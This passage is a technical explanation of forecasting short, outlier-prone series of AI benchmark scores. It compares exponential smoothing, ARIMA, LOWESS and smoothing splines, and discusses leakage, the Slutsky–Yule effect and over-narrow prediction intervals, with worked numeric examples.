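| Processor 2 | 5.40 | 3.18 | 41% | 3.0% |
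| Processor 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 79% | 16.6% |
| Traffic speed | 65.6 | 6.1 | 91% | 20.7% |

These reductions overstate the benefit, because the test scores the new method without the points it labels as outliers but scores simple smoothing on every point. The reductions are largest where the new method discarded the most points. The same scoring rule would make any method look better. On the practice series, for example, leaving out the quarter 5 error would cut simple smoothing's mean squared error by 77 percent, from 102 to 23, even though its forecasts would be the same.

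The test also leaks future data into the forecasts. The method solves for all the smoothed values at once over the whole series, so the value used as the forecast for a given time is already fitted to the observation at that time. A fair test would solve the problem again at each forecast origin, using only past data, and score both methods on all points. Without such a test, the results show that the method describes series with outliers well, but not how well it forecasts them.

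### Rankings in large comparisons

The M competitions also ranked these methods on short yearly series. M3 (2000) included 645 yearly series and M4 (2018) included 23,000, some with only 13 or 14 values to fit, and both asked for forecasts up to six years ahead. On the M3 yearly series, the damped trend did slightly better than automatic ARIMA, which barely beat persistence, and Holt's undamped trend did worse than persistence. On the M4 yearly series, automatic ARIMA did slightly better than automatic exponential smoothing, and both beat persistence. Simple smoothing did not beat persistence, and the damped trend again did better than Holt's undamped trend.

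The two families changed order between competitions, and the gap between them was small both times. Damping had a more consistent advantage. This is some support for the damped trend on short yearly data, although most of the series in these competitions come from economics, business and demographics, where sudden jumps like those in benchmark scores are less common.

The field now also includes pretrained models, which are neural networks that learn from large collections of series and then forecast a new one without further training. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 methods on 100 forecasting tasks. Its skill score, calculated for both point and probabilistic forecasts, is the average percentage by which a method reduces error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier. A method's win rate is the share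 of its comparisons with the other methods that it wins.

| Method | Win rate, point forecasts (%) | Skill, point forecasts (%) | Skill, probabilistic forecasts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 87.2 | 35.5 | 47.3 |
| Ensemble of statistical models | 47.7 | 16.4 | 20.7 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 36.2 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| Automatic Theta | 33.3 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 33.1 | 2.3 | −26.8 |
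| Persistence | 18.2 | −16.7 | −45.4 |
| Drift | 15.4 | −18.1 | −45.8 |

Theta is closely related to simple smoothing but adds a drift term. Theta and automatic exponential smoothing have almost the same win rate, but exponential smoothing has a much lower skill score, so it must lose by a wide margin when it loses. Exponential smoothing's probabilistic forecasts are also worse on average than the seasonal naive ones, which suggests that its intervals need checking even when its point forecasts look reasonable. The ensemble's result supports combining several simple models rather than picking one.

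However, little of this evidence comes from short series. Only four of the 100 tasks are yearly, and most of the others have hundreds or thousands of observations per series, often with daily or weekly cycles that persistence and drift do not model. The closest match to the practice series is a task on tourism in 178 countries and territories. Its typical series has 21 yearly values, and the first of two test origins comes after about 11 of them. The other three yearly tasks have 60 to 74 values per series.

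Shchur and colleagues also recalculated the probabilistic scores with equal weight for each data frequency, which gives yearly and quarterly tasks more influence. The statistical ensemble's win rate rose from 45.5 to 52.7 percent, and Chronos-2's lead in skill shrank from 26.6 points to 20.9. Chronos-2, a pretrained model, still won easily, but the change suggests that its advantage is smaller on shorter, lower-frequency series. Part of its overall lead also comes from extra information, such as weather forecasts and promotion dates, which the statistical models in the test cannot use. On the 42 tasks with extra data that change over time, its skill was 47.0 percent with those data and 40.9 percent without them. Series of benchmark scores usually have no comparable extra data.

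Exponential smoothing tied for the best median rank in Roque and colleagues' comparison, but its automatic version ranked 18th of 21 by point-forecast win rate on fev-bench. Neither collection consists of ten-point series with an outlier in the middle, so the choice between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for AI data rests mainly on backtests of that data.

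## Smoothing with LOWESS or a spline before ARIMA

LOWESS and smoothing splines only fit a curve to past data, so the forecaster still needs a way to extend it to the next quarter. The forecast depends mostly on the last few points of the curve, where a fit to ten data points is least reliable.

### The LOWESS algorithm

Cleveland designed LOWESS to help readers see patterns in scatterplots (*Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots*, 1979). Its main setting is the span *f*, the share of points that each local fit covers. For a series of *n* values, the algorithm has five steps.

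1. For each date, find the *r* nearest points, counting the point at that date, where *r* is *f* × *n* rounded to a whole number. Call the distance to the farthest of them *h*.
2. Give each point the tricube weight (1 − |*u*|³)³, where *u* is its distance from the date divided by *h*. Points at distance *h* or beyond get zero.
3. Fit a straight line by weighted least squares. The height of the line at the date is the smoothed value.
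4. When every date has a smoothed value, calculate the residuals *e* (actual minus smoothed) and the median *s* of their absolute sizes. Give each point the bisquare weight (1 − (*e*/6*s*)²)², or zero if its residual is larger than 6*s*.
5. Multiply the two weights together and fit all the lines again. Then go through steps 4 and 5 once more.

Steps 4 and 5 make the method robust because they give a point far from the first curve little or no weight in the next fit. Cleveland found that two rounds of these steps are enough for almost all data, and suggests a span of one half when it is unclear what span suits the data.

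### The practice series by hand

With ten points and a span of one half, each fit covers five points. The table shows the fit for quarter 5 of the practice series.

| Quarter | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 27 | 31 | 50 | 38 | 42 |
| Distance ÷ *h* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tricube weight | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

The farthest points get zero weight, so only three of the five affect the fit. The weights are symmetric, so the height of the line at quarter 5 is the weighted average, (0.67 × 31 + 50 + 0.67 × 38) / 2.34 = 41.1. The neighbors alone would give 34.5. The outlier also pulls up the smoothed values on either side, from 31 to 35.3 in quarter 4 and from 38 to 42.6 in quarter 6.

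The robust step, which is meant to remove the outlier, fails here. The median absolute residual is 0.29, so any point more than 1.76 from the curve gets zero weight. The residuals in quarters 4, 5 and 6 are −4.3, 8.9 and −4.6, so all three points are dropped. No other points had any weight in the fit for quarter 5, so there is nothing left to fit. A program then needs a fallback rule, and the obvious one, keeping the recorded value, restores the 50.

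A span of 0.7 avoids this. Each fit in the middle of the series then has five points with positive weight, and the first smoothed value for quarter 5 is 39.0. The curve is also further from the ordinary points, so the cutoff rises to 8.0 points. Only quarter 5 exceeds it, with a residual of 11.0, and the next fit lowers its smoothed value to 34.5.

If a ten-point series contains an outlier, the right span is therefore wider than the usual starting value. Cleveland's examples have 30 to 158 points. He also argues that the exact span matters little when the curve only helps someone look at a plot, because the viewer can partly correct for a poor choice by eye. An ARIMA model fitted to the curve does not correct for a poor span.

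LOWESS also uses more parameters than it seems to. Cleveland's approximation for the equivalent number of parameters is 2(1 + 1/*f*), which is 6 for a span *f* of one half. An exact calculation for ten evenly spaced points gives 5.4. A drift forecast uses one parameter, the average change. If an ARIMA model is then fitted to the LOWESS curve, its AICc leaves out the LOWESS parameters and so understates the complexity of the whole procedure.

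### When the outlier is the last point

The fits above for quarter 5 used quarter 6, which would be leakage in a forecast made at quarter 5. With only the five scores available then, a span of one half covers two or three points, depending on how the program rounds 2.5. Either way, LOWESS returns every score unchanged, including the 50. All the residuals are zero, so the robust step changes nothing.

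Widening the span to 1 restores the five-point window. The first smoothed value for quarter 5 is 46.6, close to the outlying score of 50, because the last point supplies 78 percent of its own smoothed value. A point in the middle of the ten-quarter series, with a span of one half, supplies 43 percent. The smoothed line bends so far toward the outlier that the ordinary score in quarter 4 has the larger residual, −5.5 against 3.4. Both points get zero weight in the next fit for quarter 5, which extends the line through quarters 2 and 3 and gives 33. In the final round, quarter 4 regains about half its weight, and the smoothed value for quarter 5 is 34.5.

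| Smoothed value for quarter 5 | First fit | After the robust steps |
|---|---|---|
| All ten quarters, span 0.5 | 41.1 | no fit possible |
| All ten quarters, span 0.7 | 39.0 | 34.5 |
| Quarters 1 to 5, span 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Quarters 1 to 5, span 1 | 46.6 | 34.5 |

The span therefore determines whether the forecast for quarter 6 starts from 50 or 34.5, and we cannot tell from the five scores which starting point is better.

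### Smoothing splines

Among all smooth curves *m*, a smoothing spline is the one that minimizes

Σ (*y*ₜ − *m*(*t*))² + *λ* ∫ *m*″(*t*)² d*t*

The first term is the squared distance from the data. In the second, *m*″ is the second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and *λ* sets how heavily bending is penalized. *Smoothing splines*, a set of notes from ETH Zurich, explains that the curve passes through every point as *λ* approaches zero and becomes the ordinary least squares line as *λ* grows without limit. The curve continues as a straight line beyond the last point, which gives a forecast.

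The table shows three penalty weights for the practice series, with time measured in quarters.

| Penalty weight *λ* | near 0 | 1 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed quarter 5, from all ten scores | 50.0 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| Forecast for quarter 11 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 56.9 |
| Smoothed quarter 5, from the first five scores | 50.0 | 46.3 | 43.8 |
| Forecast for quarter 6 (actual score 38) | 72.9 | 57.5 | 50.5 |

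By quarter 10, the choice of penalty makes little difference to the next forecast. At quarter 5, it changes the forecast by more than 22 points, and even the best of the three penalties gives a forecast 12.5 points too high. The spline has no robust step, so a larger penalty only spreads the outlier's effect over more quarters.

### Why cross-validation picks the wrong penalty

The usual way to choose *λ* is ordinary cross-validation. It leaves out one observation at a time, predicts it from a curve through the others, and picks the *λ* with the smallest average squared error. Berry and Helwig (2021), in *Cross-Validation, Information Theory, or Maximum Likelihood*, give a shortcut that needs only one fit for each *λ*:

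OCV(*λ*) = (1/*n*) Σ [(*y*ₜ − *m*(*t*)) / (1 − *s*ₜₜ)]²

Here *s*ₜₜ is the weight of an observation in its own smoothed value. Generalized cross-validation replaces each *s*ₜₜ with the average across all observations, so that no single point has a special influence on the choice of how much to smooth.

Both versions assume that the errors around the true curve are independent. Suppose that a generous test setup adds 3 points to a benchmark's scores for four quarters in a row. When cross-validation leaves out one of these quarters, the neighboring quarters still include the extra 3 points, so a curve that follows the bump predicts the left-out score well. Cross-validation therefore chooses a *λ* that is too small. If the bump comes at the end of the series, the forecast extends its slope.

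According to the thesis *Smoothing data with correlated errors*, cross-validation smooths too little when the sum of the error correlations is positive and too much when it is negative. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews the same problem in smoothing methods other than splines. Cleveland's suggested way to choose the LOWESS span also leaves out one point at a time, so it has the same problem.

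Maximum likelihood is a better choice. It treats the bends in the curve as random and chooses the *λ* that makes the observed data most probable. Kauermann (2007), in *A Note on Penalized Spline Smoothing With Correlated Errors*, showed that this method still works well when the assumed correlation is moderately wrong. Berry and Helwig compared six methods on simulated data with different kinds of error, and the likelihood methods beat cross-validation in most situations, especially with correlated errors. They recommend running both a likelihood method and cross-validation on real data, because the two tend to differ when the model is wrong and agree otherwise.

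Even with independent errors, generalized cross-validation also has a small chance of picking a penalty close to zero, and this is more of a concern for short series. *Behavior near zero of the distribution of GCV smoothing parameter estimates* (Wahba and Wang, 1995) gives an upper bound on the chance that its criterion has a minimum at zero. The bound shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so ten points give much less protection than a hundred. The 72.9 in the table shows the effect a penalty near zero can have on a forecast.

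### Two procedures with one name

"Smoothing before ARIMA" can mean either of two procedures, and they treat the gap between the curve and the data in opposite ways.

- **(a) Pre-smoothing** replaces the scores with their smoothed values and fits ARIMA to those. It throws the gaps away.
- **(b) Trend plus residuals** extends the smooth curve into the future, fits an ARMA model (ARIMA without differencing) to the gaps, and adds the two forecasts.

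Pre-smoothing makes sense if the gaps are errors that the forecaster never wants to predict. The second procedure makes sense if the series has a smooth trend and its deviations from that trend are partly predictable, so that a score above the trend this quarter helps predict next quarter's score.

Fitted to the first 10 quarters, the *λ* = 1 spline rises from 19.5 to 51.8, an average gain of 3.6 points per quarter. The first procedure fits ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant to these smoothed values and forecasts 51.8 + 3.6 = 55.4 for quarter 11. The second extends the curve by its last step, 3.3 points, for a trend forecast of 55.1. It then fits an ARMA model with one autoregressive term to the gaps between the scores and the curve. The last gap is +0.2 and the gaps have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −0.48, so the model subtracts 0.1, giving a forecast of 55.0.

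| Method | Quarter 6, from quarter 5 | Quarter 11, from quarter 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift on the recorded scores | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| (a) Pre-smoothing, then drift | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| (b) Trend plus residuals | 55.6 | 55.0 |
| Actual score | 38 | not yet known |

Both procedures improve on drift at quarter 5, but only by 2 to 4 points out of an error of 19.5. At quarter 10 all three methods are within 0.6 points. Pre-smoothing has larger effects on the autocorrelation of the changes, which turns from negative to positive, and on the intervals, which become too narrow because the model is fitted only to smoothed scores.

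### A test of trend plus residuals

Chen and Feng (2026), in the Paderborn University working paper *Forecasting of trend stationary time series in SAP*, built the second procedure into business software. The software estimates the trend by local polynomial regression, which is similar to LOWESS but uses one window width for the whole series and no bisquare weights. To choose the width automatically, it fits a trend, estimates from the residuals how strongly the errors are correlated, calculates a better width, and repeats until the width settles. This accounts for the correlation that misleads cross-validation.

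The forecast for *k* periods after the last date *n* is

*ŷ*ₙ₊ₖ = *m*(*n*) + *D* × *k* × (*m*(*n*) − *m*(*n* − 1)) + *ξ*ₙ₊ₖ

where *m* is the estimated trend and *ξ*ₙ₊ₖ is the ARMA forecast of the residual. The user sets *D* to 1 to continue the trend's last step or to 0 to hold the trend flat. For a benchmark still in the middle of its range, this one switch matters more than the ARMA part. In the practice series, setting *D* to 0 would lower the forecast for quarter 11 from 55.0 to 51.7.

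Chen and Feng tested the method on one series, the monthly consumer price index for cars in Germany from January 1996 to October 2024. They used the most recent 36 to 324 months of data and held back the last one to six months. They ran 54 combinations of these lengths, four of which stopped with an error. The MASE, which compares the forecast errors with persistence's errors in the training data, was below 1 in 14 of the other 50. In most runs the held-back values fell inside the 95 percent intervals or only just outside.

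| Months of data used | Runs completed | MASE below 1 | Range of MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 1 | 0.35–3.25 |
| 72 to 180 | 24 | 13 | 0.05–2.83 |
| 216 to 324 | 21 | 0 | 1.21–2.30 |

The evidence is thin, although Chen and Feng call the results promising overall. All 50 runs forecast some or all of the same six months, so they are far from 50 independent tests. For October 2024 alone, the MASE ranged from 0.05 with 108 months of data to 2.03 with 324.

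The paper attributes the poor results on long histories to a sharp change in the trend about 180 months before the end. The way MASE is calculated may explain part of them. As the history grew from 216 to 324 months, the MASE for October 2024 rose from 1.69 to 2.03, while the percentage error stayed the same to two decimal places. This suggests that the MASE rose because the earlier years were calmer, which lowered its denominator, and not because the forecast got much worse.

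The results for short series are discouraging. With 36 months of data, more than three times the length of the practice series, only the one-month test had a MASE below 1. The paper also doesn't compare its method with ARIMA on the raw data, so it is unclear whether removing a smooth trend first helped. Its intervals leave out the uncertainty in the trend, on the grounds that this error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/5). That factor is about 0.10 for 346 months but 0.40 for ten quarters, so the omission is much harder to justify for the shorter series.

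Jiao, Aue and Ombao (2019), in *Functional time series prediction under partial observation of the future curve*, also add a forecast of the remainder to a forecast of a smooth curve. They predict the rest of a day's air pollution curve in Graz from earlier days and the part of the day already observed. In simulations, their errors are smaller than those of existing methods. But their method learns from many complete daily curves, and a benchmark has only one unfinished curve.

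### What a cubic spline already forecasts

Hyndman, King and colleagues (2002), in *Local Linear Forecasts Using Cubic Smoothing Splines*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, showed that forecasting with a cubic smoothing spline is a special case of ARIMA(0,2,2). The reason is visible in a short derivation. Write each score as a point on the curve plus independent noise:

*y*ₜ = *m*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

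Differencing twice, which Δ² denotes, gives

Δ²*y*ₜ = Δ²*m*ₜ + *ε*ₜ − 2*ε*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ₋₂

The likelihood version of the spline treats the curve's slope as a random walk in continuous time. Under that assumption, each Δ²*m*ₜ is correlated only with the ones immediately before and after it. The twice-differenced noise values share terms only when they are at most two periods apart. The twice-differenced series therefore has correlations only at lags 1 and 2, as does a model with two moving average terms.

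A general ARIMA(0,2,2) model has two free coefficients, but in the spline the single penalty weight determines both. With *λ* = 1, the coefficients are −0.75 and 0.24, which correspond to a level weight of about 0.76 and a trend weight of about 0.65 in Holt's method. With these values, the three methods give the same forecasts once the effect of the starting values has faded.

Hyndman and colleagues found that the restriction does not impair the forecasts. On a short series, it also reduces the AICc penalty. The practice series has eight values after differencing twice. Counting the error variance, the spline has two parameters and the general model has three, so their total AICc penalties are 6.4 and 12. AICc would favor the spline unless the extra coefficient lowered −2 ln *L* by more than 5.6. A forecaster would still have to justify differencing twice, which made the practice series more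 variable.

If the trend in procedure (b) comes from a cubic spline, extending the curve is already an ARIMA forecast. The spline's model assumes the remaining noise is unpredictable, so the ARMA step adds something only if that assumption is false. In that case, cross-validation has probably also chosen a poor *λ*, and the curve may already contain part of the pattern. An outlier can also create an apparent pattern in the gaps between the scores and the curve. In the practice series, the autocorrelation of −0.48 arises almost entirely because the curve passes below the outlier of 50 and above the scores on either side.

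Smoothing with a spline before ARIMA is more redundant than smoothing with LOWESS, because the spline is itself equivalent to an ARIMA model. The ARIMA step then fits a second model to the spline's output, and much of the pattern it estimates is the smoothness that the spline imposed. A forecaster who accepts the spline's assumptions can use the spline's own forecast, which is 55.1 for quarter 11, and get an interval from the same model.

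No ARIMA model with fixed coefficients reproduces LOWESS with bisquare weights, because the weights depend on the size of the residuals. These weights let LOWESS ignore a bad point, which a spline cannot do. If smoothing first can improve on ARIMA for a series with outliers, this ability is the most plausible reason.

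## What goes wrong when the data are smoothed first, and when it helps

A smoother that ignores bad points ought to give ARIMA a cleaner series. This is hard to test, because two common mistakes can make useless smoothing look like a large improvement. Smoothing also makes a series seem more predictable than it is.

### Leakage in the practice series

A three-point running median replaces each score with the middle value of three, and is about the simplest smoother that can remove a one-off outlier. A trailing median uses the score and the two before it, while a two-sided median uses the score, the one before it and the one after it. The table uses persistence with each version, so the forecast for a quarter is the previous quarter's smoothed value.

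| Quarter | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 52 | |
| No smoothing | 31 | 50 | 38 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 7.5 |
| Trailing median | 27 | 31 | 38 | 42 | 42 | 45 | 8.5 |
| Two-sided median | 31 | 38 | 42 | 42 | 45 | 49 | 4.8 |

The trailing median helps in quarter 6, where the forecast starts from 31 instead of 50 and the error falls from 12 points to 7. But when scores rise steadily, the median of the last three scores is the second most recent one, so each forecast is based on a score two quarters old. The errors in quarters 9 and 10 are then 7 points instead of 3 or 4.

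The two-sided median, run over the whole series before the backtest, appears much more accurate than raw persistence only because two of its forecasts use the scores they are meant to predict. The forecast for quarter 6 is the smoothed value for quarter 5, which is the median of 31, 50 and 38. That median is 38, the actual score for quarter 6. The same thing happens with the forecast for quarter 7.

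The second mistake is to smooth the test data too. If the two-sided medians also serve as the true values, the MAE falls to 3.5. Most of this further drop comes from quarter 5, where smoothing changes the "true" score to 38 and cuts the error from 19 points to 7, although the forecast is no better.

The same thing happens with a smoothing spline followed by ARIMA. The table below uses a spline with a penalty weight of 1 and then the drift model, ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant.

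| MAE, quarters 5 to 10 | Median, then persistence | Spline, then drift |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Smoothing refitted at each origin | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| Whole series smoothed first | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Smoothed values also used as the truth | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The spline makes the forecasts slightly worse than raw drift when it is fitted only to the data available at the time and scored against the raw values. It gains 4.4 points in quarter 6 but loses 5 in quarter 7, because the outlier still pulls up the end of the curve. Smoothing the whole series first makes the spline look a third better than raw drift, and scoring against the smoothed values makes it look 75 percent better.

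Leakage is easy to introduce by accident. Some software, such as R's filter function, centers its smoothing window by default, so the smoothed values depend on later observations. Even a forecaster who refits the smoother at every origin can leak information by choosing the span or penalty once on the full series. A simple check is to replace every value after the forecast origin with arbitrary numbers and rerun the whole procedure. If the forecast changes, later data have leaked into it.

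### The Slutsky–Yule effect

Even without leakage, smoothing adds patterns that an ARIMA model will try to forecast. Let *ε*ₜ be pure noise, a series of independent draws with mean zero and variance *σ*², and smooth it with a trailing three-point mean:

*s*ₜ = (*ε*ₜ + *ε*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ₋₂) / 3

The original series has no autocorrelation, but the smoothed series does. The variance of *s*ₜ is *σ*²/3. Neighboring smoothed values share two of their three noise terms, so their covariance is 2*σ*²/9 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 2/3. At lag 2 the values share one term and the autocorrelation is 1/3. Beyond that they share none, and it is zero.

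An *n*-term moving sum or average of independent values has an autocorrelation of (*n* − *t*)/*n* at lag *t*, for lags up to *n*. The formula appears in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937), the English publication of work by the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky. He calculated ten-term moving sums of the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery. The sums rose and fell in waves, and he plotted one stretch beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877 to show the resemblance. The British statistician George Udny Yule reached the same finding independently in 1927 (Mahon and Davies, 2009, *The Meaning of Slutsky*), and the appearance of waves in averaged noise is now called the Slutsky–Yule effect.

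Longer windows make the false pattern last longer. The autocorrelation of a ten-term average is still 0.5 at lag 5, and TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)* shows the same slow decay by comparing a short and a long window. In the practice series, the spline with a penalty weight of 1 shifts the lag-1 autocorrelation of the changes from −0.50 to +0.64. The negative value comes from the outlier and the positive one from the smoother, so neither helps forecast quarter 11.

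A plot of the autocorrelations does not reliably expose the problem. McElroy (2012), in *The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations*, simulated 50 values of a four-term moving sum of noise. The true autocorrelations are zero beyond lag 3, but the estimates formed a smooth wave that crossed the usual significance limits of ±0.28. Those limits assume pure noise. The correct limits for a four-term sum are ±0.46, and none of the estimates beyond lag 3 exceeded them.

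McElroy also points out that a common transformation can create such a sum. The difference between a quarterly value and the value four quarters earlier is the sum of the last four quarterly changes. A chart of year-on-year gains in a benchmark score is therefore already smoothed, and may show waves of fast and slow progress even if the quarterly changes are independent.

### Why the intervals shrink

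The same three-point mean shows what happens to prediction intervals. With a very long history, the ideal model can recover the past noise values almost exactly from the smoothed ones. When it forecasts *s*ₜ₊₁, it therefore knows *ε*ₜ and *ε*ₜ₋₁, and its forecast is

(*ε*ₜ + *ε*ₜ₋₁) / 3

The only unknown part of the next smoothed value is *ε*ₜ₊₁/3, whose standard deviation is *σ*/3. The model's 95 percent interval therefore extends 1.96 × *σ*/3, or 0.65*σ*, on either side of its forecast. That is a third as wide as the proper interval for the next raw value, which extends 1.96*σ* on either side of zero.

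The interval is also centered in the wrong place. The raw value *ε*ₜ₊₁ is independent of the forecast, whose variance is 2*σ*²/9, so the difference between them has variance *σ*² + 2*σ*²/9 = 11*σ*²/9 and standard deviation 1.11*σ*. The interval contains the raw value when the two differ by less than 0.65*σ*, which is 0.59 standard deviations of the difference. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of this is about 45 percent.

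A forecaster who checks the interval against the next smoothed value sees no problem, because the coverage is exactly 95 percent. The model also appears to explain two-thirds of the variance of the smoothed series, although the raw series is unpredictable. Against the raw values, the model's mean squared error is 22 percent higher than that of always forecasting zero.

On the practice series, spline smoothing cuts the margin of the 95 percent interval for quarter 11 from 15.2 points to 3.2, which makes the interval far too narrow to cover another jump like the one in quarter 5. Intervals can be too narrow even without smoothing. In *Déjà vu*, automatic ARIMA models were fitted to the raw data of 826 real yearly series, and their 95 percent intervals contained only 77 percent of the true values.

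### Briggs's argument against smoothing

The statistician William Briggs has made the best-known case against smoothing before modeling. In *Class 81*, he objects that a smoothed series is the output of a model, and that fitting a second model to it as if it were data ignores the first model's uncertainty. Suppose the first model estimates an average with variance *b*, and single observations vary around the average with variance 1. A forecast of the next observation should have variance 1 + *b*, but a forecaster who treats the estimated average as known uses 1.

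He makes an exception only for data measured with error, and even then he wants an estimate of the error from outside the series, because the series alone cannot show how much of its movement is error. Climate Audit's *Spline Smoothing* (2009) extends the warning to splines, which it says have "no magic statistical properties".

Briggs, in *Demonstration of how smoothing causes inflated certainty (and egos?)*, tested the argument by simulation. He generated two unrelated series of 64 independent values, smoothed both with a rolling average, and tested whether they were correlated. He repeated this 500 times for each window length from 2 to 12. With a ten-point window, about half of the tests found a significant correlation, when only 5 percent should have. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, cites Briggs when it advises users never to fit a model to a rolling average.

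A critic quoted in the comments on the simulation objected that the test assumes independent values and that Briggs should have allowed for the autocorrelation his smoothing created. This is a fair point about the size of the effect. By a standard approximation, the 55 smoothed pairs carry about as much information as 8 independent ones, which alone would give a false positive rate of about 45 percent. A test that allowed for this would remove most of the false findings. Briggs replied that some would probably remain, and that the question concerned the original values. The objection does little to help a forecaster, because the ARIMA software calculates its intervals as if the smoothed values were the data.

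Pollock (2014), in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, disputes the idea that filters create cycles. He argues that pure noise already contains cycles of every length, so a filter only strengthens some and weakens others. He adds that a symmetric filter, which looks equally far into the past and future, does not shift the peaks in time. Both points are correct, and they matter to an economist describing past booms and slumps. But the strengthened cycles in noise still don't help predict the next value, and a filter that uses future values leaks information about them into the data used to make the forecast.

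Pollock accepts the word "spurious" in one case, the large cycle that appears when a straight line is removed from a random walk. The cycle's length depends on the length of the sample, at about 1.27 cycles per sample, so ten quarters of data would show a cycle of about eight quarters. An ARMA model fitted to the gaps around the line would then forecast the cycle's next turn, even though each change in a random walk is independent of the last.

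### Ways around the objections

Leakage is the easiest problem to avoid. A forecaster can fit LOESS only to the values up to the forecast origin and accept a less reliable fit at the end of the curve. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* rejects LOESS for real-time use because it needs both past and future points, but that is true only of a curve through the middle of a series. The paper fits its own splines only to values up to the origin, and the same can be done with LOESS.

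Averages over separate blocks avoid the false autocorrelation of a running mean because no random value enters two of them. A commenter from GraphPad made this point under Briggs's simulation, using ten-year blocks as the example. This works for independent noise but not for a series that drifts like a random walk. If monthly scores follow a random walk and the forecaster averages them by quarter, the changes from one quarterly average to the next have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 4/19 (0.21). Taking the last score in each quarter avoids this.

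The most complete answer to Briggs is a state-space model, which estimates the signal and the noise together. One equation describes the recorded score as a true level plus measurement noise, and another describes how the true level changes between quarters. For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 independent questions and the models solve about half of them. The noise in a score then has a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25). Suppose also that the true level changes each quarter by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points (a variance of 9).

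Let *P* be the variance of the error in predicting next quarter's level. Seeing the new score reduces it to 25*P*/(*P* + 25), and the next quarter's change adds 9. The variance settles where

*P* = 25*P* / (*P* + 25) + 9

which gives *P* = 20.2. The model then moves its estimate of the level by *P*/(*P* + 25), or 45 percent, of each forecast error. This is simple exponential smoothing with an *α* of 0.45. The variance of the forecast error for the next score is 20.2 + 25 = 45.2, so the 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 13.2 points.

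Suppose the forecaster smooths the scores with these same weights, then fits a random walk to the smoothed levels. The point forecast is the same, but the 95 percent interval is too narrow. The smoothed level changes by only 3 points in a typical quarter, so the interval is plus or minus 5.9 points and contains the next score 62 percent of the time. It is too narrow even for the true level, whose prediction error has a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

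The number of questions gives the outside estimate of error that Briggs asks for, and repeated runs of one model on the same test could give another. Without one, a series of ten observations shows only very roughly how much of its movement is signal and how much is noise. The calculation also assumes normal noise, so a single 15-point outlier would still distort the result.

### Studies that smoothed first

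The Google Trends study meets several of these conditions. It forecast weekly flu hospital admissions in the United States one week ahead, from October 2022 to April 2024, with an ARIMA(1,1,1) model refitted on the latest 104 weeks. The researchers smoothed the numbers of Google searches for flu-related terms, which the model used as extra predictors, but not the admissions. They scored the forecasts against the actual admissions.

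Google reports search volumes from a random sample of searches, so the numbers change from one day's download to the next. This is measurement error in Briggs's sense, and the researchers compared 27 downloads of the same searches to check that smoothing reduced it. They smoothed only the 622 of 1,155 series that looked noisy enough to need it, fitting a spline to each and replacing the latest value with the last fitted point. They chose the smoothing penalty on training data by how well the curve predicted the next raw value.

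The table gives the mean squared error relative to the same ARIMA model without search data, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Search data used | National | State average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Similar searches grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped, then spline-smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The 58 percent improvement at the national level comes from the whole procedure. Grouping the searches produced most of it, and the splines cut the remaining error by about 12 percent at both the national and state levels. The significance tests compare the full procedure with ARIMA alone, so none of them isolates that 12 percent. At the national level the tests disagree, with a paired t-test giving a p-value of 0.37 and a Diebold–Mariano test giving 0.044. The state-level p-value is about 3 in a million, but that test treats 4,080 forecast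 errors as independent, even though flu waves reach many states in the same weeks.

The researchers found leakage in earlier work on the same kind of data. Fenga (2020) combined a seasonal ARIMA model with a wavelet filter, which smooths a series by splitting it into fluctuations of different lengths, and reported better forecasts than ARIMA alone. Forecasters need a comparison much like this one, between ARIMA on smoothed data and ARIMA on raw data. But the reported gain cannot be trusted, because the filter used the entire series, including the periods to be forecast. In the practice series, the same mistake made smoothing appear to improve forecasts greatly when it actually made them worse.

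*Déjà vu* smoothed the target series itself, using 3,830 series from the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions as test data. For each smoothed history, it found the most similar series in the M4 competition data and forecast the median of what happened next in them. It measured errors against the actual values. The yearly series are the most relevant here because half of them have 17 or fewer values in their history. They also need no seasonal adjustment, so the comparison isolates the effect of smoothing. The table shows the average MASE for different LOESS spans, where *h* is the six-year forecast horizon.

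| Smoothing | One similar series | 500 similar series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.649 | 2.828 |
| Span 0.7*h* | 3.474 | 2.774 |
| Span *h* | 3.345 | 2.783 |
| Span 1.3*h* | 3.252 | 2.820 |

With a single match, the heaviest smoothing cut the error by 11 percent. With 500 matches, the best span cut it by 2 percent and the heaviest by 0.3 percent, probably because combining 500 series already removes most of the noise. The researchers picked the span of 0.7*h* on the same series they used for scoring, which slightly overstates its benefit, but all three spans helped. The gain is good evidence for smoothing short histories when looking for similar ones, but weaker evidence for smoothing before ARIMA, which has no matching step to improve.

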